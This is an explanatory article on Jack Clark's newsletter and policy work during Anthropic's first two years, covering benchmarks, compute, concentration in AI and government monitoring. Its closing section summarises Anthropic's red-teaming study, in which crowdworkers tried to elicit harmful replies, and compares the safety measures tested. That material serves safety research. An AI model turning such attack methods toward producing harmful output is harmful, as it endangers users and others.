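# Jack Clark's newsletter and Twitter posts in Anthropic's first two years, 2021 to 2022

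## What Clark told readers about the new company, and when

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that he began in 2016. On its subscription page, he says he was the world's only distributed-systems reporter, at The Register, and then its only neural-network reporter, at Bloomberg. He then joined OpenAI, the laboratory behind the GPT models, where he became policy director before leaving in December 2020. Anthropic released no product until Claude in March 2023. In the 27 months between those dates, Clark continued to publish the newsletter, Twitter posts as @jackclarkSF, an annual Stanford report called the AI Index, and policy papers. Outsiders who wanted to know the new company's purpose could read these, along with Anthropic's own announcements and research.

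### The newsletter and its vocabulary

Each numbered issue of Import AI summarises a handful of papers and news stories and ends with a short piece of science fiction. *Import AI 289*, from the spring of 2022, covers a US ruling on the copyright of AI art, a solar-powered poem generator and a government report on measuring bias, then ends with a story set on an abandoned moonbase in 2080. The tone is chatty but the layout is strict. Most items close with a paragraph headed "Why this matters", where Clark mostly keeps his own opinions, separate from his summaries of other people's work.

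Almost every issue of the newsletter mentions large generative models. These are neural networks that learn from a vast body of text or images to produce similar text or images, and people can use them for many different tasks. The standard example in these years was OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It learned by predicting the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet.

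Compute is the computing power used to train and run such models, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips. In *Import AI 299*, from the summer of 2022, Clark cited the chipmaker NVIDIA's figure that training a model of GPT-3's size took 24 days on 1,024 of its A100 chips, even after a software update had cut ten days. Parameters are only a rough guide to compute. Clark pointed out in issue 281 that Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, took about 3.55 × 10²³ operations to train, compared with 3.14 × 10²³ for the larger GPT-3.

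In *Import AI 230*, Clark reported that a Google system had scored 90 on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests used to compare AI systems, where people score 89.8. SuperGLUE was less than two years old. It had appeared in early 2019 because systems had already done so well on its predecessor, GLUE, that the scores were no longer informative. Clark called this saturation and saw it as a problem for anyone trying to follow the field, because once systems reach the top of a test, nobody can tell from it how much better the next one is.

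### "Something new with some colleagues"

Clark also told readers in that issue, dated 4 January 2021, that he had left OpenAI. The notice is the third item, after a US military funding bill and a video of dancing robots. He wrote that he was working on "something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. He said he would keep researching AI assessment and working on AI policy "at a range of organizations", that the 2021 AI Index was nearly ready, and that Import AI, which had always been a personal project, would continue. His policy work included co-chairing a project to define and classify AI systems at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

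A reader in January could therefore tell what Clark meant to keep studying. The notice didn't specify whether the new venture was a company, a charity or a research group, and it gave no reason for the departure. Journalists later gave a fuller account. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior staff in late 2020, that they founded Anthropic early in 2021, and that seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. Amodei attributed the move to trust and shared values among the founders, and declined to say whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI.

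In a notice dated 28 May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The company planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large-scale AI systems that are steerable (people can direct them), interpretable (people can inspect their workings) and robust (they hold up under unfamiliar conditions). It meant to make large models more reliable, build tools for looking inside them, and bring human feedback more closely into their development and deployment. It also listed its staff's earlier work, including GPT-3 and research on scaling laws, the measured patterns in how a model's average error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow.

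Amodei, by now the chief executive, added that the goal was to make research advances that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then to deploy those systems for people's benefit, though the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". So almost two years before Claude came out, the company had publicly said it intended to build large models and eventually put them into use, but the notice gave no date and didn't describe a product.

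Clark announced the company himself three days later, in *Import AI 251*. He placed the announcement fourth of seven items, between a Facebook tool for testing language models and a South Korean rival to GPT-3, and left it out of the issue's title. He wrote that since leaving OpenAI he had been thinking about AI policy, about measuring and assessing AI systems, and about how to contribute to AI's development "in an increasingly multi-polar world". He said he had co-founded Anthropic, "a new AI safety and research company", with some of his most treasured colleagues, and that the company was busy with its research agenda and hoped to share more later in the year.

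Clark then advertised for technical people to measure and assess "our AI systems" and to work on policy that would increase the information available to governments. He said anyone with a "particularly crazy high-impact idea" about AI policy could email him.

The two announcements emphasize different aspects of the company. Clark does not mention the $124 million, the investors or the large amount of compute the research would need. The clearest sign in his item that Anthropic would build its own models is the word "our". He emphasizes measurement as a service to governments, which the company's notice barely touches. This fits the rest of the issue. Two items earlier, he had asked readers to fill in the OECD's survey on classifying AI systems, saying that making such systems more "legible" to policymakers would make good regulation easier to write. Clark still uses that word on the *About*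 page of his website to describe roughly what he sees as his purpose in life. He writes there that the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world legible to large numbers of people. A reader who knew only the newsletter would have expected Anthropic to resemble a testing and policy institute more than it did, though Clark did link to the company's website, where readers could find the rest.

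Clark also used "multi-polar" in the next item in the issue, on the Korean model, which is subtitled "The multi-polar generative model era arrives". There he lists groups in China, Russia and France, along with the open-source collective Eleuther, that were all building models in the style of GPT-3. Together, the two items suggest that he saw Anthropic as one more entrant in a field that OpenAI no longer had to itself, though he did not put it that way in the announcement.

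### Money, research and a model held back

Anthropic's second funding round was nearly five times the size of the first. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates it to 29 April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round; he later went to prison for fraud. His associates Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, and Tallinn invested again. Perrigo puts the investment through FTX at $500 million, which would be most of the round.

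Anthropic said that the money would build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of computationally intensive models. The company had about 40 employees, so the money came to roughly $14.5 million per employee, which is hard to explain unless much of it was for compute. Amodei spoke of exploring the "predictable scaling properties" of these systems while watching for abilities and faults that emerge unpredictably. He also said that the company was gradually assembling the pieces of "usable, integrated AI systems", the closest thing in the notice to a mention of a product.

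Anthropic had no product for the public to use in these two years, which people sometimes call its quiet period, but it published a good deal of research. The same notice summarises that work. Researchers had partly reverse-engineered the behaviour of small language models. They had developed baseline techniques for making large ones "helpful and harmless", improved on them with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and released a dataset to help other laboratories do similar work. They had also analysed the sudden jumps in ability that come as models grow, and the implications for society.

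Perrigo reports that by the summer of 2022 Anthropic had just finished training a chatbot, which its staff named Claude, and that Amodei chose to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do", he said, but he added that it was "not totally clear-cut". He repeated the account on a podcast, which NDTV reported on in February 2026, and said that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, while the world "gained a few months". NDTV dates Claude's release to March 2023.

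It seems safe to accept that a version of Claude existed before ChatGPT, since Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has said so consistently and on the record more than once. The motive for not releasing it is harder to check. Perrigo's profile relies largely on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees, and the story reflects well on the company. Perrigo writes that many people in AI safety took the decision as evidence that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim. People outside the company could not have drawn that conclusion in 2022, because they had not been told about the decision.

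### Import AI on its author's company

Import AI regularly covers start-ups raising money. The issue in which Clark announced that he had left OpenAI reported that the chip company Graphcore had raised $222 million. In early 2022 he reported a $125 million round for Cohere, which sells access to language models. Clark (2022) published *Import AI 293* on 2 May, three days after Anthropic announced its own $580 million round. The issue covered the $65 million raised by a new company called Adept but did not mention Anthropic's round, which was about nine times larger. The next six issues, up to number 299, did not mention it either, although number 298 reported that the search engine You.com had raised $25 million.

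Clark may have kept his employer's fundraising out of his personal newsletter simply out of good manners, and a glowing item about it would have been worse. Declaring an interest is a separate matter, and he did that in other items. In the Adept item, he included a "Bias alert" to tell readers that one of the founders was a former OpenAI colleague whom he liked. When he covered the AI Index, he said that he co-chaired it, and when he publicised a Stanford competition for auditing AI systems, he said twice that he was one of the organisers.

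Clark was less consistent about naming Anthropic. Issue 280 cites *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an Anthropic paper, as evidence that larger language models produce more toxic text unless someone intervenes, but does not say whose paper it is. Issue 286 opens with an essay on machine consciousness by "my colleague, Amanda Askell", under a subtitle about views from inside a lab, but does not name the lab. In *Import AI 294*, Clark (2022) explained Facebook's release of a large language model as a reaction to companies that sell or restrict access to theirs, and referred readers to a recent paper he identified as his own, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. He did not mention Anthropic, where he had written the paper. At that point, Anthropic had released research and a dataset but no model.

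Clark had announced where he worked, and in May 2022 *Big jump in public face biometric dataset size*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, quoted Import AI and called him a co-founder of Anthropic. But a newcomer to the newsletter could read several issues without learning that the person assessing Cohere's prospects had a stake in another company working on language models. In issue 298, responding to an argument that AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was getting too much money, Clark disagreed "as someone who works at the intersection of AI capabilities, policy, and alignment". He described his profession but did not mention that his company had raised $580 million for safety research a few months before.

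In issues 280 to 289, Clark named Anthropic in a comment on the industry only once, in issue 286. He was writing about Aligned AI, a new safety company founded by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong. He noted a "flurry" of such companies, among them ARC, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and did not say that one of them was his. He then mentioned, as a parallel development, a growing number of companies working on large generative models, such as Cohere and AI21. He thus listed Anthropic with the safety companies and not with the model developers, although Anthropic had said in its first funding notice that the money would go towards developing large-scale AI systems. The grouping may have been casual, since the item was about safety start-ups and Cohere and AI21 were only examples.

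## Import AI on benchmarks, compute and who can build large models

Clark wrote little about Anthropic in Import AI but a great deal about the AI industry. He worried that AI systems were mastering benchmarks faster than researchers could write new ones, that progress increasingly depended on compute, and that only a few companies could afford enough of it to build the largest models.

Clark had all these interests before Anthropic existed. He covered SuperGLUE's launch in issue 143, in 2019, and the contest between states over chips in issue 181, almost a year before he left OpenAI. The newsletter also depends on what other people publish. An item about benchmarks or chips shows that Clark noticed something and thought it mattered, but not that Anthropic was acting on it.

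### Tests that wear out

When Google's system passed the human score on SuperGLUE at the end of 2020, Clark called it good news, because a high score across such varied tests suggested a fairly general system, but also bad news, because the benchmark was now saturated. Microsoft had briefly led the table with 89.9, and only 0.2 points separated Google, Microsoft and the human baseline. Clark thought the field needed harder tests, and many more of them, grouped into suites.

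When the leading systems all score about 90, a gain of a tenth of a point may come from chance or from errors in the answer key, and a big improvement in ability may hardly show. Once scores stop moving, governments that depend on other people's testing can't tell whether the systems have stopped improving too, which is partly why Clark proposed in issue 265 that they do their own.

The platform Dynabench keeps its tests from becoming outdated by adding to them. Researchers upload language models, people look for places where the models do badly, and their findings become new test data. In issue 251, Clark reported that researchers at Facebook and Stanford had built an extension, Dynaboard, which scores a model on several qualities, such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and lets users decide how much each should count. Facebook gave the example of an engineer working on small embedded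 devices, who would have no use for a model ten times more accurate if it was too big and slow to run. The drawback is that two users who choose different weights can get different winners from the same results. Clark explained in the item that he wrote about benchmarking so often because he considered it "the key to understanding where we are with AI development".

By the spring of 2022 Clark had broader evidence from a study of 1,688 benchmarks by researchers at the Medical University of Vienna and Oxford, which tracked how scores changed over time. Scores rose fairly steadily on some benchmarks, such as the image-recognition test ImageNet, but on others they levelled off, or stood still and then jumped. Only 1,111 of the benchmarks, or 66%, had three or more results from different dates. In issue 288, Clark took this to mean that about a third of benchmarks were "functionally useless",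 and called them "meaningless" in the headline. He connected the study to his usual complaint that "we're smashing through benchmarks faster than we're creating them".

The third of benchmarks with only one or two results doesn't really support the complaint. So few results can't show a trend, but the most likely reason for them is that few researchers used the tests, and some of the tests may have been new. The benchmarks where scores had levelled off support the complaint better, as does the researchers' finding that people created fewer new benchmarks in 2020.

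A test can also mislead people well before any system reaches the top score. In *Import AI 269*, from autumn 2021, Clark noted that a paper on unsolved problems in AI safety mostly recommended building more tests. Three issues earlier, he had described how one kind of test goes wrong. DeepMind researchers had tried to make language models less toxic by filtering their training text, blocking some of their output and steering them as they generated text. The automatic toxicity scores improved. But after the strongest measures, most of the text that the scoring software still marked as toxic seemed harmless to human readers, and the filters were removing too much text about marginalised groups.

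In the report on bias that Clark covered in issue 289, the US standards agency, NIST, acknowledged a similar weakness, calling the methods for detecting poor performance and harm in these models "imprecise and non-comprehensive". Clark thought it rare for a government document to show such familiarity with recent technology. He also warned that developers needed to put more resources into measurement before NIST started to build standards "on wobbly ground".

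Clark returned to the dangers of measurement in the short story that ends *Import AI 309* (2022). It is about a society run according to a secret set of welfare measures called MOTHER. People report more joy and less conflict, while machines quietly take over the work that humans thought was still theirs. His listed inspirations include Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

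### Compute as the scarce input

In his January 2021 item on Graphcore, Clark explained why the chip start-up faced a hard market. NVIDIA had designed its processors to handle thousands of shapes at once for video games, and neural networks need the same kind of parallel arithmetic. NVIDIA then invested in software that made its chips a good fit for AI. Earlier start-ups that challenged the big chipmakers, such as Tilera and Calxeda, had failed. Clark still expected someone to succeed eventually with chips designed for AI from the start, because buyers would want more computing for their money.

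By the autumn he was arguing that compute could replace other resources. Microsoft researchers had built a facial recognition system using a vast set of artificial faces, generated from a 3D model and a library of handmade parts, without directly using real ones. In issue 269, Clark wrote that data was "just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". A company with enough computers could generate training examples that others would have to collect.

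This works less well for language, as Clark's own coverage shows. In issue 266 he described Google research which found that translation systems gain more from text people originally wrote in a language than from text translated into it. The researchers worried that machine-written text would spread across the web and degrade models later trained on it. Clark compared this to private companies polluting a commons for short-term benefit.

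The same researchers had worked out a scaling law for translation, in which performance depended largely on the model's total size and on how that size was split between the encoder, which processes the original text, and the decoder, which produces the translation. With laws like this, a laboratory can train small models, measure how the error falls as size increases, and estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. Clark pointed out that people have more reason to spend the money if they can predict the result.

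However, a falling average error doesn't show which new abilities a model will have. In issue 263, Clark described a Google model with 137 billion parameters that writes computer code. When the researchers gave their models only a few examples of a task, performance jumped unevenly as the models grew, and a larger model could suddenly do something a smaller one could not. Clark found this both useful and potentially worrying. It also made his interests in benchmarks and compute hard to separate, since laboratories could plan how much compute to buy but still needed tests to find out what the resulting models could do.

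Clark called the contest between states over chips "chiplomacy". In issue 266 he applied it to the European Commission's plan to fund chip design and production, and to US pressure on the Dutch government to stop ASML from exporting its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. He told readers to watch Taiwan because of the chipmaker TSMC.

In 2022 the US government ordered NVIDIA to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips, and any future equivalents, to China. In *Import AI 301*, Clark (2022) interpreted the order as a bet that AI training chips mattered strategically, that American chips were better than Chinese ones, and perhaps that future AI systems would be powerful enough to justify withholding the hardware. In late October, after the government announced wider controls, Clark (2022) told readers in *Import AI 307* that the measures were meant to destroy China's growing chip industry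 and that they should expect a response.

### Universities, states and a few companies

In issue 264, from the late summer of 2021, Clark wrote that one of the newsletter's regular subjects was "power: who has it and who doesn't". He said that people who could build models like GPT-3 had a lot of leverage over the direction of AI, and that universities had less because they didn't build them. As an example, he described a Stanford group that had released Mistral (no relation to the later French company), a tool to make training large language models easier. The group also released ten models in the small and medium sizes of GPT-2, with snapshots saved during training. Clark compared these to petri dishes that come with a record of how the organism grew. The models were useful for research, but GPT-2 was the predecessor of GPT-3, so one of the world's richest universities was starting a generation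 behind.

Clark also reported that more countries were building large models. The South Korean company Naver trained HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters, on a large amount of Korean text. In issue 251, Clark said he would wait for technical details before treating it as comparable to GPT-3, but he was struck by Naver's claim to have secured "AI sovereignty". He argued that models reproduce the culture in their training data, so countries care about whose data it is. The field could therefore spread to more countries while only a few organisations in each one did the work.

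Clark thought China was organising the work differently. In issue 288, he described how researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and two research institutes had trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters on a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors. They also showed that their software could handle a model with 174 trillion. The model they trained was about eleven times the size of GPT-3, but this overstates the difference because its "mixture of experts" design used only part of the network on each piece of text. Clark described the paper as basically a summary of the engineering, so it was weak evidence that China had a better model.

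Clark wrote that governments, universities and companies in the West almost never trained large models together, and that "a tiny number of private companies" had the knowledge of how to do it. He called this dangerous because those companies would control the supply of trained people, universities would become irrelevant to work at the largest scale, and governments would depend on firms with little incentive to put national security ahead of profit. He made a similar complaint on Twitter that August, in posts archived as *Thread by Jack Clark* (2022).

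He named one exception, BigScience, a collaboration led largely by the start-up HuggingFace, which used a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries signed up, and they trained a 176-billion-parameter model called BLOOM on 384 A100 chips over three and a half months. This was close to the arrangement Clark had asked for, and in issue 309 he called it a milestone. But the model disappointed him. He complained that its makers had flattered it by comparing it with OPT, a Facebook model he considered poor, and that it wrote code no better than an open model with 20 billion parameters.

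In issue 299, Clark reported that the best openly available language model was now Chinese. Tsinghua researchers had trained it on about 400 A100s, with help from a local start-up, only weeks before the US stopped sales of that chip to China. He also observed that few universities had tried to reproduce the leading code-writing models, because they lacked the computing power and the skills. In a survey of 480 language researchers that he covered in issue 301, 82% expected industry to produce the most cited work of the next decade, and 74% thought that companies already had too much influence. The *State of AI Report* for 2022, which he summarised in issue 309, found that universities did almost none of the large-scale work. It also found that open versions of GPT-3 had appeared within about 14 months, so the leading companies' advantage didn't last very long.

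### Open release and the "proprietary labs"

The image generator Stable Diffusion was the strongest challenge to concentration in 2022. Google had built a rival system without releasing it, and OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 with filters. In *Import AI 300*, Clark (2022) described Stable Diffusion as a natural consequence of such restrictions, since limits on one model give people a reason to build another without them. He called it an example of "libertarian AI". Stability.ai, which made the model, said it had trained it over a month on a cluster of 4,000 A100s, and Clark noted that very few laboratories had even a thousand.

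Stability.ai also publicly released the model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run and alter it. In issue 301, Clark reported that training had cost less than $600,000 and that Stability's head, Emad Mostaque, had paid for it himself. If all 4,000 chips had run for a month, that would be about 21 cents per chip-hour, far below commercial rates, so the training probably used only part of the cluster. From this cost, Clark concluded that one wealthy person could now pay for a model that almost everyone could use, and that the safety controls on commercial products would not restrain it. He also doubted that anyone could enforce the licence's ban on harmful uses.

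Clark worried about a few companies controlling AI, but he also worried about powerful models being openly available. In issue 307 he covered CarperAI's plan to release a language model trained with human feedback, meaning people's judgements of its answers. He expected it to be by far the most capable language model on the open internet. Researchers could study it freely, but people could also misuse it more effectively. He compared such models to a machine gun and older ones to a pistol. Until then, he wrote, models like this had mostly stayed inside "proprietary labs (e.g, Anthropic, OpenAI)". Earlier in the year he had listed Anthropic with the safety start-ups, but here he grouped it with OpenAI as a company that kept its best models to itself, still without mentioning that he had co-founded it.

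He treated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November, partly as another threat to shared resources. In December he reported that the programming site Stack Overflow had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT, because thousands of plausible but often wrong answers were overwhelming the volunteers who checked them. He expected more cases like this, and added that in a few years such systems might be better than people.

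Clark came closest to reconciling his warnings with his job in issue 263, in August 2021, three months after he announced Anthropic. He was about to give a talk at Stanford on the centralisation of resources and power in AI. He wrote that large models revealed "very significant power asymmetries" and that people should try to "increase the number of actors" able to work on them. Founding another laboratory adds an actor, and his use of "multi-polar" in announcing Anthropic is consistent with that aim. But he did not offer this as a defence of the company, and another well-funded private laboratory would do little for the universities he was worried about.

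A year later Clark sounded more resigned. In issue 298 he responded to an artist who had called DALL-E a scam. He argued that models this expensive were mostly bound to become products, "at least under capitalism", and that people might feel very differently about one offered as a public good. He did not say whether Anthropic's models would be products or a public good.

Clark stated the problem most sharply in early 2023, after Google announced a system that generates music from written descriptions and said it had no plans to release it. He complained that the future was locked in a data centre, "experimented with by small groups of people who are aware of their own power" and afraid to use it. He wondered how AI might develop if publicly funded research groups, rather than large corporations, built such systems. The programmer Simon Willison copied the passage onto his blog on 5 February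 (*4 items tagged “jackclark”*). By then Anthropic had been holding back its own model, Claude, for about half a year.

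## The AI Index, the plan for government monitoring and Anthropic's own papers

In Import AI, Clark mostly commented on other people's measurements, but he helped make measurements in his other work. He co-directed Stanford's annual AI Index, proposed that governments build their own monitoring teams, and co-authored Anthropic papers that tested large language models.

### The AI Index

The AI Index gathers data on AI from universities, companies and public bodies into one report, written mainly for policymakers. Clark ran it with Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International. The 2021 edition came out on 3 March and had chapters on research, technical performance, the economy, education, ethics, diversity and national policy. It listed Clark under the OECD and another intergovernmental group, the Global Partnership on AI, because Anthropic wasn't publicly announced until nearly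 three months later. The 2022 edition listed him under Anthropic and the OECD.

Clark told VentureBeat (2021) that the main story of that year's report was that "AI is industrializing", and that nobody quite knew how to assess this because so much of the data was missing. The AI Index (2021) reported that the fastest time for training an image recognition system on the ImageNet dataset fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, although the fastest teams also used many more chips. Training a system to a fixed level of accuracy, which cost one team about $1,100 in October 2017, cost $7.43 by 2020.

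GPT-3 was an exception. The same report noted that it cost so much to train that only a few well-funded organisations could build anything similar. The word "industrializing" covers both the falling cost of familiar techniques and the rising cost of the newest systems.

One of the report's nine main takeaways was that AI ethics lacked benchmarks. Its own ethics chapter illustrates the problem, since the highlights are a count of conference papers with ethics-related words in their titles and a list of the year's most-covered news stories. These measure how much people were talking about ethics, but not whether any AI system treated people fairly. Clark argued to VentureBeat that without a shared set of tests, discussion of bias would stay "really fuzzy", which suited anyone who preferred to pretend the problem didn't exist. Stanford HAI, which hosts the report, announced it in *The 2021 AI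 Index* (2021), where Clark said that governments needed to spend more on gathering data about AI and that researchers needed to develop harder tests.

That autumn the Index started looking for the missing measures. In issue 269 of his newsletter, Clark advertised contract work, at more than $100 an hour, searching the research literature for ethics and alignment metrics that the Index could chart over time. He didn't ask for particular qualifications and thought the work could suit anyone from a master's student to an independent researcher.

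The AI Index's next edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, had a new chapter on technical AI ethics. Its best-known result was that a language model with 280 billion parameters, built in 2021, showed 29% more "elicited toxicity" than a model with 117 million parameters, the state of the art in 2018. The chapter also covered CLIP, a model that links images with text, which had misclassified images of Black people as nonhuman at more than twice the rate for any other race. Clark told Stanford HAI that bigger and more capable systems were more likely to produce outputs that were not in line with human values. That is a broad conclusion to draw from findings on toxicity and bias, and Anthropic's own tests later in 2022 had more mixed results.

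Clark and Perrault's introductory letter again described the "industrialization" of AI, this time citing investment. They wrote that private investment had risen 103% in a year, from $46 billion to $96.5 billion. The body of the report gives the 2021 total as $93.5 billion, which matches a 103% rise, so the letter's figure is probably a mistake. The number of newly funded companies fell slightly, from 762 to 746, while funding rounds of $500 million or more rose from four to 15. Anthropic announced a round of that size six weeks after the report appeared.

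The AI Index was independent of any one company, but it relied heavily on people who worked for AI developers. Its 2022 steering committee and researchers included Clark and staff of Google, Microsoft, Cohere and AI21 Labs. The report gave their affiliations, and people who build models often know best how to test them. Even so, the Index left governments relying on industry staff for much of their information about the industry.

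Officials also have to agree on what they are counting. According to the OECD's biography of him, Clark co-chaired its working group on classifying and defining AI systems. He had publicised the group's survey in the newsletter issue that announced Anthropic. The OECD's framework, published in February 2022, describes a system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task. Two systems built on the same model can therefore fall into different classes if one recommends films and the other screens job applicants.

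### A plan for governments to do their own measuring

Clark gave his fullest account of what he wanted from governments in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, written with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that AI kept catching governments by surprise because they lacked detailed and timely information about it. Officials had been unprepared for deepfakes and for the rapid spread of facial recognition through private companies such as Clearview AI. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening groups of experts, a slow and haphazard method they did not use to manage inflation or road traffic.

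Researchers had worked on these technologies for more than a decade before they reached the public, publishing scores, datasets and papers throughout. Whittlestone and Clark concluded that governments could have foreseen much of this if someone had been collecting the data.

They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. A single test can show that a face recognition system makes more errors on some groups of people. Because companies update their systems often, the test must be repeated to find out whether an update has fixed the problem or made it worse.

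Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to start with systems already in use. They modeled this on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit which found that commercial face analysis systems performed differently depending on a person's gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark proposed running such tests continuously rather than occasionally, and publishing rankings so that buyers could compare products and companies would have a reason to improve them. They suggested something like the Energy Star labels on household appliances.

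They also wanted officials to follow research before it turned into products. Officials could count papers to see which subjects were attracting attention, use benchmarks to see where systems were improving, and estimate from papers how much compute each result had required. If the cost of an experiment rose ten or a hundred times, a government would know that its research grants had become too small. For subjects that mattered to national security, such as software that recognises a speaker's voice, officials could map which institutions were making progress and who worked with whom.

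Governments could pay universities or companies to do some of this work, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted public bodies to set the goals and keep the core data and tools. Officials would then get answers to their own questions and learn enough about the technology to advise the rest of government. They also worried that industry would otherwise write the testing standards and end up assessing its own systems. They thought projects like the AI Index, which Clark was running at the time, couldn't replace government monitoring, because their hosts lacked access to government data and some of the projects might not last long.

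The paper suggested eight pilot projects. In one, officials would survey AI datasets to find out who was missing, then pay for new data to fill the gaps. In others, they would run competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, keep a national record of harm caused by AI, or track which tasks companies were handing over to AI. In the pilot closest to Clark's newsletter, they would monitor how much of the world's AI talent, data and compute each organisation controlled, so that governments knew whom they might need to regulate.

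Whittlestone and Clark acknowledged that the plan could fail if a government set up a measurement body that was disconnected from decision-makers and produced information they couldn't use. They therefore wanted each pilot to address a question that some department was already asking. They also conceded that datasets and metrics would never capture all of AI's effects on society, and that some fields are very hard to measure. In robotics, for example, robots break, experiments are expensive, and no two laboratories have quite the same physical conditions. Amazon ran an annual contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017. Whittlestone and Clark understood that the company dropped it because progress had been slower than it hoped.

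Clark presented the paper in issue 265 and asked government officials to get in touch. VentureBeat covered it the same week and described him as OpenAI's former policy director, although the paper listed his affiliation as Anthropic.

The plan's most serious weakness is that it mostly leaves out models that companies have not released. Whittlestone and Clark specified in a footnote that governments would examine what was commercially available and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get. In the autumn of 2022, officials following that rule could have tested GPT-3 but not the unreleased Claude. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could restrain advanced AI, goes much further. It recommends requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, and legally protecting employees who speak out. Without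 these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

Whittlestone and Clark had a partial answer to this. They noted that a language model's potential for benefit and harm grows with the compute used to train it, so governments could watch for large concentrations of compute and identify the likely developers of powerful systems early. They also allowed for companies and governments to share confidential information about emerging security threats. But their main method for estimating compute was to read published research, and a company can train a model without publishing anything. Still, under the narrower plan a government could probably have started testing commercial products straight away, whereas compulsory reporting would have needed new laws.

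### What Anthropic's researchers could and couldn't predict

Whittlestone and Clark had cited scaling laws as a reason to think governments could anticipate some of AI's progress. Six months later, Clark and 29 colleagues at Anthropic wrote that those laws reveal little about particular abilities. The first author, Deep Ganguli, had served on the steering committee for the 2021 AI Index while at Stanford. Clark was the last author and the contact for questions.

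Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) began *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* with what is predictable. A model's average error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in scale cuts it by about the same proportion. They wrote that this predictability "de-risks" investment in large models, and they expected many more companies to build them for profit, scientific interest and prestige.

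Particular abilities don't follow such a smooth curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict on a given day than on average over a season.

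Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. A model that got each digit of a three-digit answer right 20% of the time would solve about 1% of the sums. At 43% per digit it would solve 8%, and at 93% it would solve 80%. Steady improvement on digits can therefore look like a sudden jump in arithmetic. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). It weakens the claim that something abrupt happens inside the model. It helps a regulator less, because the regulator needs to know when a system will start giving correct answers and may not have thought to measure the digits.

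An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, though they thought nobody should use such models for this task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts have used. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS made more of these errors overall. Nobody had designed the model to predict reoffending, so a government running a fixed list of tests would probably have missed this ability.

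The paper's first policy proposal was for governments to give universities free or heavily subsidised computing through national research clouds. Academics had less access to compute than companies did, and often had to study the largest models through paid services that companies controlled. The paper estimated that training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, compared with $5 billion for building the Large Hadron Collider. It acknowledged that giving more people compute could make safe development harder to coordinate, but argued that the added risk was small because academics had less reason to sell what they built.

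They also proposed better evaluation tools, research into why abilities appear suddenly, and more red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They wanted AI companies to experiment with unusual forms of governance, such as board members who represent civil society. Citing Whittlestone and Clark, they repeated the call for governments to measure and monitor AI systems in use.

Anthropic published its own red-teaming results that August in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. The researchers tested four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters), and the workers didn't know which version they were talking to. Another model, trained on workers' judgements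 of which of two replies was more harmful, scored the results.

| Type of model | Safety measure | Resistance to attack as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | No clear change |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear change, and little better than plain |
| Rejection sampling | Model drafts 16 replies; scoring model keeps the two least harmful | No clear change, but strong at every size |
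| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewards replies that the scoring model rates highly | Increased, matching rejection sampling at the largest size |

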